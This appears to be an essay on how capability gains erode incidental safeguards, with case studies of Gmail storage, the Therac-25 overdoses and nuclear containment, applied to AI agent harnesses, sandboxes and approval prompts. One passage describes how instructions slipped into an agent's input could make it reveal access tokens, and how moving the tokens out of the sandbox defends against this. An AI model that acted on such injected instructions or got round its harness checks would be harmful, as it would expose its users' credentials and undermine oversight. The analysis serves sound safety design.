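# When capability gains remove the constraints that forced safe engineering design

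## How a shortage can act as a safeguard

Engineers sometimes build a safe system because a weak machine or a small memory leaves them no other option. When the machine gets stronger or cheaper, they can drop the safe design, perhaps without knowing that it protected anyone. This has happened with radiotherapy machines and nuclear power stations, and it is a current problem for AI systems, whose limits can change with each new model.

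Email is a small everyday example. When Google (2004) announced Gmail, co-founder Larry Page described a user who had to "delete email like crazy" to stay under a four-megabyte limit. Liedtke (2024) reports in *A 20-year email revolution that began on April Fool's Day* that the leading webmail services of the time held 30 to 60 emails, while Gmail's one gigabyte held about 13,500. Page showed a reporter an inbox with no delete button in its main window, on the grounds that nobody would need one. Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail, told Liedtke that people had lived with "storage scarcity" for so long that deleting had become "a default action", and that his team wanted to change that.

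The old limit on mailbox storage presumably existed because disks cost money, but it also protected people. A thief who broke into a mailbox of 50 messages could read only those 50. Cheap storage changed that for companies and private users. *The Importance of Deleting Old Stuff*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes how hackers greatly embarrassed Sony by publishing its executives' old emails. Schneier (2016), in *Data Is a Toxic Asset, So Why Not Throw It Out?*, points out that some of the records thieves took from the US government's personnel office were decades old. The limit was crude protection, though, because a full mailbox gave its owner no reason to delete sensitive messages rather than bulky ones.

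### Safeguards that nobody designed

A capability gain is an increase in what a system can do, or a fall in the cost of doing it. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm, whether or not anyone put it there for that purpose. A structural safeguard is part of a system's construction and works without anyone choosing to obey it. An incidental safeguard exists only as a side effect of a limit, or of a design that engineers chose for other reasons. The mailbox limit was both structural, because users could not ignore it, and incidental, because its purpose was not to protect them. A fence around a field is structural but not incidental, because someone built it to keep people out.

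The closest thing to a theory of the incidental safeguard comes from privacy law. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) describes "latent structural constraints", which are practical difficulties that arise from the state of technology and stop people from doing something on a wide scale, although nobody imposed them for that reason. Its main example is the paper court file. Anyone looking for a stranger's social security number had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through what might be thousands of pages. The files were public and the search was legal, but it was too much work to do often. Courts removed this protection when they put searchable documents on public websites. No legislature had voted to remove it, whereas repealing a privacy statute that gave the same protection would have been a public event.

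Surden also explains how a structural safeguard differs from a rule. A driver can break a speed limit, and the law deters speeding only through the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the chance of conviction times the size of the penalty. If a car's computer limits its speed to 100 miles an hour, police don't need to enforce that limit, as long as the driver can't tamper with the computer. For workplace safety, CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* similarly ranks removing a hazard, substituting something safer, and engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation above training and protective equipment. The higher-ranked measures work "without significant human interaction", while the others need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

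In Surden's account, a structural constraint tends to hold completely or not at all, so the protection can vanish abruptly when a new technology removes the difficulty behind it. Incidental safeguards are the most exposed because nobody is looking after them, as nobody was looking after the inconvenience of the records office. The owner of a fence, by contrast, notices when it falls down and has a reason to repair it.

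### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools, for instance to search files, run programs or send messages. What it can do in practice depends on what people connect it to. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives email as an example. A model may be capable of corresponding with strangers, but it cannot do so until someone gives it access to a mail system. Access to cloud accounts and passwords matters more, because an agent can use it to allocate itself computing resources or widen its own privileges.

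The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, task steps, checks and permissions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its requests to the right tools. Code that the model writes can run in a sandbox, a separate environment where the model can also edit files. The model can only request an action, such as deleting a file. Whether the file is deleted depends on the harness and the permissions that people have set.

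The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Instructions, earlier conversation, file contents and tool results all take up room in it, and a long job can fill it. Compaction then replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary so that the agent can continue. The summary leaves things out, and, as Anthropic notes, it is hard to predict which details later steps will need.

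An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow an agent's next action before it runs. Some check of this kind is clearly needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions early incidents in which agents took irreversible, harmful actions that their users had not anticipated.

Much of a harness exists to make up for a model's weaknesses. *Harness design for long-running application development*, by an engineer at Anthropic, observes that every component encodes "an assumption about what the model can't do on its own", and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. People who maintain harnesses therefore face a version of the Gmail decision with each new model, because they have to decide whether to remove a component that no longer makes up for a weakness.

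### Four ways to lose protection

Sometimes a limit on capability was the only protection, so removing it leaves none. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case about satellite tracking of a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that society had expected the police not to log a car's every movement for a very long period, and that in the main they "simply could not" (reprinted by TeachPrivacy). AI developers can explicitly rely on similar limits when they make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes one form of safety case based on the premise that the system is "not capable of causing serious harm", which no longer holds if the system gains that capability.

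In other cases engineers kept a protection because it also helped performance. Anthropic's engineer had a coding agent build one feature at a time while a second agent checked each piece. When a newer model could manage without these steps, the engineer stopped dividing the work and moved the check to the end. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that adopt AI, illustrates the incentive behind such choices. Containing a system and restricting its privileges reduce the losses from a breach, but they need not make anyone more productive. Nobody has to argue for a safeguard that also raises output, but once a better model removes that benefit, someone has to justify paying for the safeguard on safety grounds alone.

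Success can also make a protection look unnecessary. Before the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996, its engineers had run full-flight simulations without the real guidance units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated those units. A good record under the old conditions is evidence only about those conditions. A related idea is risk compensation, or taking more risk because an activity has become or feels safer.

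Finally, the protection can stay the same while the volume of activity outgrows it. This increases exposure, the number of occasions on which something can go wrong. Suppose one item in a hundred is faulty and a checker catches nine faults in ten. Out of 1,000 items, one fault gets through. Out of 10,000, ten get through if the checker can keep up. If the checker still has time for only 1,000, the other 9,000 go unexamined and 91 faults get through in total. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the effort of applying for software jobs used to keep the number of applications manageable, but AI-assisted applications now flood the public portals. Volume often grows when something gets easier or cheaper. Economists call one form of this the Jevons effect, in which total use of a resource rises after people learn to use it more efficiently.

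### Five questions for any case

The cases differ a good deal in their machinery, but the same questions apply to each:

1. Which limit did the capability gain relax?
2. What protection came with that limit?
3. Did anyone know that it was protective?
4. What replaced it?
5. What evidence is there of harm?

Limited email storage made people delete messages regularly, which left less to steal. Hardly anyone seems to have seen this as protection, and Google's announcement treats deleting only as a chore. Where anything replaced the limit, it was a deletion policy, which people have to remember and obey. Responsible Data's *Does your organisation have a data deletion policy?* (2015) quotes Schneier's judgement that if Sony had had an aggressive deletion policy, much of the leaked material "couldn't have been stolen". That is plausible, but one company's leak doesn't show how often such harm occurs,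 and the webmail limit never applied to a company's own mail servers. Gmail's connection to the Sony case is looser, and rests on Liedtke crediting Gmail with increasing storage in workplace accounts too.

People rarely defend a protection they have not noticed. Surden proposes looking for such protections before a new technology spreads, by listing the kinds of expense and effort it will reduce and asking what unwanted conduct they have been holding back.

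A deliberate safeguard can work better than the limitation it replaces. In an early design for Anthropic's hosted agents, access tokens (digital keys to other services) sat in the same environment as the code the model wrote, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input might get it to reveal the tokens. One remedy was to narrow what each token allowed, but that relied on the model being unable to do much with a limited token, and the company's engineers expected this assumption to weaken as Claude got smarter. They moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach instead. This protection no longer depends on what the model can do with a token, so a more capable model weakens it less.

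### The case against missing the old limits

Scarcity can also prevent safety work. The Ariane 5 accident, discussed above as a case of misplaced trust, also involved a computer with too little spare capacity. The guidance software failed while converting a number too large for its new format, and the backup unit, which ran the same software, failed as well. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board heard that they had not protected all seven because of a target that capped the computer's workload at 80 percent. They chose which three to leave unprotected by reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and they were wrong about one. The engineers made that mistake, but with more spare computing power they would have had less need to choose.

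Many old safeguards also worked badly. Surden concedes that structural constraints block harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct. Paper files kept social security numbers hidden, but they also hid everything else from people with good reasons to look. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some friction is "load bearing" but presumes by default that more of it is bad. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, Gao defends the slowness of democratic government but wants to remove language barriers because they shut citizens out of debate and public services.

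Less careful engineering can benefit society. Software companies can fix a product after sale by sending out a patch, at almost no cost per copy. *Sell First, Fix Later*, a mathematical model of that market, shows that this gives them a reason to release buggier products sooner. Yet in the model, a monopolist still releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because buyers would gain from having the flawed version earlier. This result concerns bugs that a patch can fix, and it is much less reassuring where the first failure injures someone.

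Removing a useless part is an improvement. Anthropic had built its harness to clear the context window and start afresh because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the limit. The next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, so the resets became "dead weight". But it can be hard to tell which parts are useless. When Anthropic's engineer first cut a harness back radically, performance fell and it was difficult to see which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time and reviewing the result worked better. However, the review assessed only the quality of the finished application, so a component whose only value was preventing a rare accident would probably have seemed useless too.

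## Therac-25: software in place of hardware interlocks

In late 1982 the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) released the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Three died from the overdose or its complications, although one of the three already had terminal cancer. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get detailed information about how AECL developed and managed its software, so the company's motives remain partly guesswork.

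### What the hardware used to do

An interlock stops a machine from operating unless some condition holds, such as a microwave oven's door being closed. On the Therac-25, the critical condition was the position of a turntable that moved different equipment into the path of an electron beam. *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the 1993 paper, explains the danger. To treat shallow tissue, the machine used the electrons directly, and magnets on the turntable spread the beam to a safe concentration. To reach deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that this treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment did. A third position held only a mirror for lining up the patient. If the machine fired the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong place,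 nothing weakened the beam before it reached the patient.

AECL's earlier Therac-20, developed with the French company CGR, added a computer to an older accelerator that worked without one. The computer only made the machine more convenient to use. The Therac-20 kept the older machine's mechanical interlocks, and separate circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control from the start. Software both positioned the turntable and checked its position, and AECL chose not to duplicate all the old hardware protection.

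Both machines used PDP-11 computers, so the capability gain came from giving software more to do, not from a new kind of processor. Leveson and Turner cite no AECL document that explains the decision. They describe it as part of a wider trend in which companies decided that hardware backups were not worth the expense, or trusted software more than hardware.

### Fast editing and a counter that rolled over

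On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The screen showed her settings as verified, but the software had gone wrong in four steps:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the software marked data entry as complete and began setting up the machine for X-rays.
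2. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds. A delay routine ran several times during this period and was supposed to notice edits, but it looked for them only while a certain flag was on. It switched that flag off at the end of its first run, so it missed any later edit.
3. A separate task, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The set-up routine finished, found data entry marked as complete and did not look at the mode again.

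The machine then fired with X-ray settings while the turntable was in the electron position. The error was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in under a second, compared with the prescribed 180. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the console reported an underdose. It also displayed "Malfunction 54" but let the operator resume treatment by pressing one key, and she did.

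The fault appeared only when someone typed quickly, so an experienced operator was more likely to trigger it than a slow one. After a second patient received a fatal overdose on April 11, the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the error, and needed practice before he could type fast enough. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) reports a compatible result from a formal model of the machine. If the operator follows the expected sequence, the modelled design fires X-rays only with the filter in place. It tolerates repeated presses of the enter key but fails when the operator selects the mode again.

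The second fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient. While the machine waited to start, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable each time. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the variable was nonzero. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, and the full beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL fixed the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

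This software check took the place of a turntable interlock. It ran in the same program and relied on the same shared memory as the functions it was supposed to monitor.

### The same bug on the Therac-20

At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. After the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented with the students' odd ways of editing entries on the screen. Leveson and Turner recount that he traced the blown fuses to the same bug that had caused the overdoses. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance on that machine.

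The two machines differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, and the Chicago finding concerns only the editing fault, not the counter fault. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that the hardware had been protecting patients from the software.

The case also shows why a good safety record is not enough to infer that a safeguard is unnecessary. Suppose software makes a dangerous error in a fraction *f* of treatments, and hardware stops a fraction *c* of those errors. The rate of injuries is then *f*(1 − *c*). If *f* is one in 1,000 and *c* is 0.999, there is one injury per million treatments. A group of hospitals could give 100,000 treatments and probably see none. If they then removed the hardware, they could expect 100 injuries in the next 100,000. From the clean record, they could have inferred that the combination was safe, but almost nothing about *f*. To estimate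 *f*, they would have needed to count how often the hardware stopped an error. The blown fuses in Chicago were a rough count of this kind, but nobody recognized them as signs of software errors until the Tyler accidents.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a statistical paper on self-driving vehicles, calculates how far a failure-free record can carry over to new conditions. Its method assumes that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Even then, in a worked example, 200 failure-free scenarios under the new conditions give a confidence of 0.844, and a further 1,000 from the old conditions raise it only to about 0.899. Removing an interlock breaks the assumption, because an error that used to trip a breaker can now reach a patient.

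The Therac-25 soon had a good record of its own. According to Leveson's chapter *Medical Devices*, its software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL mistook this reliability for safety. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before its first serious accident.

### How AECL counted software, and how it answered complaints

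In March 1983 AECL analyzed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It noted that software does not wear out, and attributed computer errors to faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10<sup>-11</sup>, or one in 100 billion, and of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. Leveson found no justification for either number. Computing Cases' *System Safety*, a teaching text on the accidents, links the neglect of software to AECL's reuse of code from the Therac-6 and Therac-20.

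After the accidents, AECL did assign software a failure rate of 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour, or about one failure in 14 months of continuous running. It used this figure for every kind of software event, citing the software's past performance. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, another sidebar to the 1993 paper, compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. By contrast, the 2006 edition of the international standard for medical software required manufacturers to assume that a hazardous software failure was certain, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy that considers the rule highly problematic. The rule was unrealistic as an estimate, but it made designers ask what would protect the patient when the software failed. The 2015 edition dropped it.

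AECL's confidence also affected how it handled complaints. After the first accident, in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch arrangement and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000).

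That claim misled the next hospital. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, staff considered her heating pad as a possible cause. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, they had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned. AECL told them the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. In Tyler, AECL staff reportedly said they knew of no overexposures. Leveson and Turner find this odd, since AECL surely knew at least about Hamilton. By rejecting each report as impossible, AECL helped keep overexposures off the official record, which it then used to reject the next report.

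Operators had grown complacent too. One testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible because there were "so many safety mechanisms". At another clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Nearly all were harmless, so operators got into the habit of resuming treatment, much as people can come to accept a coding agent's approval prompts without reading them.

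### What the corrective plan put back

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and demanded a full corrective plan. AECL's first version of the plan, in June 1986, consisted mostly of software changes but included a new circuit that could shut off the beam independently. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA called the plan insufficient and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. Leveson and Turner report that one of the FDA's directors wrote that he was "not convinced that there are not other software glitches".

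The final plan, of July 1987, included:

- an independent hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse;
- a sensor on the turntable that let operators see its exact position;
- an interlock that required the X-ray target and filter to be in place in X-ray mode;
- a block on the beam when the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions;
- a full stop after any dose-related malfunction, so that operators had to re-enter the treatment settings before restarting.

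AECL fixed the two known bugs and made more than 20 other software changes. After a further safety analysis, it added hardware interlocks for beam spreading and energy selection because an outside inspection of the code could not establish high confidence in it. The earlier Therac-20 already had hardware protection for beam spreading.

### Confidence, cost, bad code and weak reporting

Unlike the limits on mailbox storage, these interlocks were a deliberate safeguard, and they were standard in the industry. AECL knew what they were for and judged that software could do much of their work. Past success seems to have contributed to that judgement, but it is unclear how much. The evidence includes the assumptions in the 1983 analysis, Leveson's reading of the case, and an exchange after the Tyler accidents in which AECL called an interlock added by a Vancouver clinic redundant and users disagreed.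 No available document shows an AECL engineer citing the Therac-20's record as a reason to remove its hardware interlocks.

Cost probably mattered as well. The Therac-25 was more compact than its predecessor, its new accelerator design was cheaper to produce, and leaving out duplicate circuits would have saved more money. Cost is hard to separate from confidence in the software, because a manufacturer with doubts would have had a strong reason to pay for the circuits.

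Poor software engineering is a stronger rival explanation. *Therac-25 software development and design* describes a program that one person wrote over several years, with very little documentation. A manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then admitted under questioning that he meant "2,700 hours of use". Simultaneous tasks shared memory without proper coordination, allowing race conditions. Better practice might well have prevented both known faults, but it would not have made the interlocks unnecessary, because the Therac-20 had one of the same faults and injured no one. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, also doubted that testing could find every error that depended on an operator acting within a very short time.

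Weak incident reporting helps explain why there were six accidents, but it can't explain the first. Hospitals had no legal duty to report injuries to the manufacturer, and AECL had no proper system for following up the reports it received. In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a turntable check independent of the computer. Canadian regulators asked for one in November, but AECL did not install one. Four of the six accidents came after the consultant's report. Such a check would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam settings were wrong.

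AECL also changed the accelerator, the role of the computer and the interlocks in a single new product. If it had instead removed one component at a time from a working machine and recorded the faults each interlock caught, it might have found the editing bug before it harmed any patients.

A later review, *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), reports that software still often replaces standard hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Leveson contrasts the usual probability estimates with the US Navy's submarine safety program, which accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy had lost no submarine in the program in 54 years, after losing one every three years on average before the program began. This is also an argument from a good record, but Leveson uses it to justify keeping the safeguards that produced that record.

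Leveson and Turner require that no single software error be able to cause a catastrophe, but they don't insist that every protection be a physical device. In its final safety analysis, AECL left beam shut-off and dose calibration without additional hardware interlocks because it considered the code straightforward and the inspection had found no way for it to go wrong. Leveson and Turner doubt that anyone could be so sure about a program this complex.

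## Nuclear reactors that outgrew their containment buildings

Unlike AECL, which knew it was leaving interlocks off the Therac-25, American nuclear engineers lost a protection without removing anything. During the 1960s they designed power reactors several times larger than any then running, and they still put each one inside a containment building. But containment buildings had been a dependable last barrier partly because earlier reactors were small.

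*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) traces how regulators came to realize this. Walker wrote it as historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with full access to its records. He often criticizes the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe.

### Decay heat and the last barrier

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water flowing through the core carries the heat away. In an emergency, control rods drop into the core and stop the splitting, but the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep giving off "decay heat". Right after shutdown, this is about 7 percent of the reactor's previous output, according to Walker, which is enough to melt a core that has lost its water. The usual example of such a "loss-of-coolant accident" is a broken pipe.

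Radioactive material from the fuel has to pass three barriers to reach the public. *Proving the Principle*, the Idaho National Laboratory's own history, lists them as the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel pressure vessel that holds the core, and the containment building. The containment building is a steel and concrete shell, often with a dome, that can withstand a sharp rise in pressure.

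The AEC regarded the containment building as independent of everything inside it. Experts were confident that the building would prevent a massive release even if a small reactor's core melted through the pressure vessel. In 1964 and 1965, AEC scientists worked out a worst-case accident in which a large amount of radioactivity escaped because someone had left a door open.

### From 200 to 1,065 megawatts

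Manufacturers built bigger plants because the cost per unit of power fell with size. The first privately owned commercial reactor, Dresden in Illinois, completed in 1959, had an electrical output of 180 megawatts. In December 1962 a group of utilities ordered a 550-megawatt plant in Connecticut, more than twice the size of any reactor in operation. In 1963 General Electric sold the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at a fixed price, expecting to lose money on it. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority chose two 1,065-megawatt reactors for Browns Ferry, Alabama.

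The industry called its method "design by extrapolation". Engineers designed larger reactors without waiting to learn from the previous size, and they had operating experience only up to about 200 megawatts. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. By the time Oyster Creek started commercial operation in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants.

A plant of this type turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity. A 200-megawatt plant would therefore produce about 40 megawatts of decay heat immediately after shutdown, and one of the Browns Ferry reactors would produce more than 220. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion, so the buildings had less space per megawatt to absorb heat and pressure. Experts began to fear that a large molten core would burn through the pressure vessel, then through the concrete floor and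 into the ground. They called this the "China syndrome", after the direction the fuel would travel. The molten fuel might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release gases that exploded.

The containment building was a deliberate safeguard, but its ability to hold a melted core was at least partly incidental. That ability depended on the core being small, and nobody had chosen small cores for that purpose.

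Two other protections weakened at the same time. Utilities wanted to build closer to cities, which reduced the protection that distance provided. Regulators were also falling behind their workload. Their staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970, while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, according to the NRC's short history.

### The advisory committee and the Ergen report

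The first warnings came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who reviewed each application. In November 1965 its chairman, W. D. Manly, wrote to the AEC about the danger that a pressure vessel could burst and break through containment. Manly considered this very unlikely, but he argued that new safeguards would be "desirable, even prudent" as reactors became more numerous, larger and more powerful, and were built closer to cities. One industry representative asked, "Is this just thinking up things to protect against?" The AEC nevertheless tightened its standards for making and inspecting the vessels, and by July 1968 the committee was satisfied with progress on that part of the problem.

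In the summer of 1966, the committee was reviewing a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point, near New York City, that would be three times as large as the first. It asked what would happen if the core melted. General Electric had no way to cope with a melted core. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the pressure vessel but did not consider it a proven safeguard. Both companies relied on preventing a meltdown, and they agreed to improve their emergency cooling.

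The committee approved both plants but drafted a strongly worded letter to the AEC. It wanted reactors that could survive a melted core even if emergency cooling failed, and it hoped such designs would be well developed within two years. The commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back because they feared the public would misunderstand it and it would hurt the industry. They offered to set up a task force instead, and the committee agreed.

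William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned that its report might be too optimistic. The AEC had asked for an answer in about two months but waited a year. In the report, published in October 1967, the task force expressed confidence in existing emergency cooling but conceded that if the cooling failed and much of the core melted, current knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that containment would hold. It recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on what the committee most wanted, designs that could survive a meltdown.

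This admission mattered because a containment building offers much less protection when its failure is not independent of the accident. Suppose a core melts once in 10,000 years of operation. If the building fails in one case out of 100 for an unrelated reason, such as an open door, a large release happens once in a million years. If the melted core itself breaks the building half the time, a large release happens once in 20,000 years, even though the building is just as strong.

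### Emergency cooling without a full test

From then on, the AEC concentrated on keeping the core from melting. Emergency core cooling uses tanks, pumps and sprays to put water back into the reactor after a leak. According to *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on the history of nuclear risk, designers had to assume that the largest pipe broke, the power went out and the most critical active component failed, all at once. That was a demanding standard, but emergency cooling still depended on more conditions than a concrete wall did. It needed water, a backup power supply, and operators who left it running.

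Nobody had tried emergency cooling in a real reactor. The AEC had hoped to have a test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Tests), ready by 1965 to study loss-of-coolant accidents. In 1967 the AEC changed the project's main purpose to testing emergency cooling, and the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Poor management by the contractor and strict quality standards caused more delay. The AEC was also moving money to a different kind of reactor, the fast breeder. Its yearly spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Budget officials had asked why such research should grow when the AEC was licensing reactors it judged safe.

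In late 1970, researchers in Idaho ran a test with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break, then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the emergency coolant out of the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The model was a poor guide to real plants because it had a single cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to judge those plants.

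The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and at first did not tell even the congressional committee that oversaw it. After the story reached the newspapers, the AEC issued interim rules in June 1971. These limited the temperature of the fuel cladding in an accident to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit and required manufacturers to assume that emergency water injected during the first phase of the accident would miss the core. To comply, some plants would have to reduce their power by an estimated 2 to 8 percent, reversing a little of the growth in reactor size.

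Critics and some of the AEC's own scientists thought the interim rules were too weak. Public hearings began in early 1972 and ran for 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule of 1974 made modest changes, including lowering the cladding temperature limit to 2,200 degrees.

Meanwhile the AEC had asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a major accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) dates the start of the work to a meeting in March 1972. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, the method AECL later applied to the Therac-25. In October 1975 the team concluded that nuclear power was far less risky than fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics said that the study had missed many routes to an accident and that its data did not support its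 summary. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978. The emergency cooling worked, and the cladding stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The test was much better evidence than the 1970 test, although LOFT's heat output was only about a sixtieth of a Browns Ferry reactor's.

The delay looks different depending on whether one counts from the order for Oyster Creek or from the start of its commercial operation:

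| Response | Date | Years after the order (1963) | Years after operation began (1969) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee raises core melting | 1966 | 3 | 3 years before |
| Ergen report | 1967 | 4 | 2 years before |
| Interim cooling rules | 1971 | 8 | 2 |
| Public hearings | 1972–73 | 9–10 | 3–4 |
| Final cooling rule | 1974 | 11 | 5 |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1975 | 12 | 6 |
| First LOFT test with a nuclear core | 1978 | 15 | 9 |

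Because the reactors were slow to build, regulators had six years' notice. The AEC used part of that time to require better emergency cooling, but it did not use it to find out whether the cooling worked. People writing safety rules for AI systems may not get as much notice.

### What happened at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open on a roughly 900-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle because they did not recognize that the reactor was losing coolant, partly because their instruments were unclear. About half the core melted before anyone understood what was happening and flooded the core with water.

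The containment building held. The NRC reports that the reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 and that fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies of the local population over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

The containment building held, but the accident did not test the China syndrome, because the pressure vessel also held and the molten fuel never reached the concrete floor. The NRC took days to rule out a hydrogen explosion in the vessel, which its chairman feared might make a breach of containment more likely. About 144,000 people left the area during those days.

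The AEC and NRC had focused their work on emergency cooling on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the accident began with a small mechanical failure that the operators made much worse. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. Wellock credits Rasmussen's earlier study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident. The NRC responded with stricter operator training, research on small leaks and a new office to review reports from operating plants. LOFT later tested small leaks as well.

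### Did safety practice catch up?

There is a good case that it did. The advisory committee spotted the danger before the large plants were running, and their designers improved the emergency cooling in time. Walker concludes that the outstanding questions about emergency cooling eventually turned out to be resolvable, and notes that the AEC could always have ordered plants to run at lower power. Designers also addressed the melted core. Regulation (2025) describes newer reactors with a core catcher, or with a system that floods the core with enough water to halt a meltdown, though these features tended to make plants bigger and more complex.

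But much of this came late. The large plants began operating years before the LOFT tests, so for a time their safety depended on calculations and on no serious leak occurring. In July 1975 Physics Today published the summary of an American Physical Society study that still called for a "greatly expanded" program of reactor safety research. In March of that year, a technician at Browns Ferry who was using a lighted candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation on some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

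Containment took the longest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained after Three Mile Island that engineers had not designed the buildings of the time to contain a meltdown. Most were designed to withstand three to four atmospheres of internal pressure and might survive more than six, but nobody had shown that this margin was enough for a large melted core. In April 1980, nearly 14 years after the advisory committee drafted its letter, the NRC was still hearing proposals for a building that could withstand a meltdown (*Briefing by R & D Association on Containment Concept*, 1980).

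The record therefore suggests that safety engineering caught up on emergency cooling after a large pipe break, but that protection against small failures and adequate containment came late and depended partly on luck. That luck did not hold in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the power supply at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Without power for cooling, three cores melted, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped from their containments.

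## Safer cars and faster driving: the evidence on risk compensation

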